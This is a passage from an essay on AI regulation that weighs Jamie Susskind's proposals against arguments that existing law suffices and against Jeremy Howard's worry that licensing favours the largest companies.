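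A duty to act with integrity would have covered ChatGPT on the day of its release, but OpenAI would have learned very little from it about what to do. Rules that last tend to be vague. Susskind accepts this because he expects regulators and courts to make vague tests more precise over time. That works better when the technology changes slowly enough for them to keep up.

### Is existing law enough?

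Some lawyers think AI needs little new legislation. Ian McDougall, president of the LexisNexis Rule of Law Foundation, argued in New Law Journal's *Do we really need legislation on AI?* (2025) that a "panicked rush to legislation" was unnecessary. Some cases support his view. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal used the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation to hold Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares.

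Susskind rejects the idea that technology is a lawless "wild west", and told Democracy Paradox that judges could sometimes do "not a bad job" with old discrimination laws. But he also gave examples that those laws don't cover. Facebook once patented a way to judge people's creditworthiness by that of their friends, and an insurer might charge drivers more for having a Hotmail address because Hotmail users apparently crash more often. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race and sex, but not email address.

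The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, found that the law of England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against the harms of advanced AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). In New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026), Mary Young of the law firm Kingsley Napley examines the difficulty of applying misrepresentation law to language models. An AI system is not a legal person, so a claimant has to show that its developer, its operator or the company that used it is responsible.

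Susskind has not replied to McDougall, but his premises suggest an answer. Existing law often works by letting one person sue after one harm, which suited the airline passenger. It does less about harms spread thinly over millions of people, and it doesn't limit a company's power until somebody wins. This is a good argument for filling gaps in the law and giving regulators more power, but it doesn't show that Britain needs a single AI law, since Parliament could amend equality and consumer law instead.

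### Would licensing help the largest companies?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, raised a more troubling objection in July 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed licences for developers of the most capable models. Howard feared that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to get a licence and shut out independent developers, who might help to find and counter threats, as they have in cybersecurity. He preferred to regulate applications and require disclosure, so that the law dealt with real harms and held the people most responsible for them liable.

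This objection applies to Susskind by his own standard, because he wants to reduce unaccountable power and licensing is among the tools he proposed. He has not answered Howard directly, but his views suggest a reply. The Irish Times reported his view that today's weak rules already favour large companies, which comply easily, over small ones without large legal teams. He also wanted competition regulators to act against concentrated power, and asked for licensing only of "certain products". Licensing products is closer to Howard's idea of regulating applications than to requiring a licence to train a model.

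The reply works for the debt chatbot, where a regulator can test one product for one purpose. It works less well for a model that is dangerous regardless of what anyone builds with it, because a regulator would have to control who may train or release it. Each refusal would leave the licensed companies with one fewer competitor. A republican would have to choose between a few powerful companies under close supervision and a larger number that nobody could supervise properly. Susskind has not said publicly which he would prefer.
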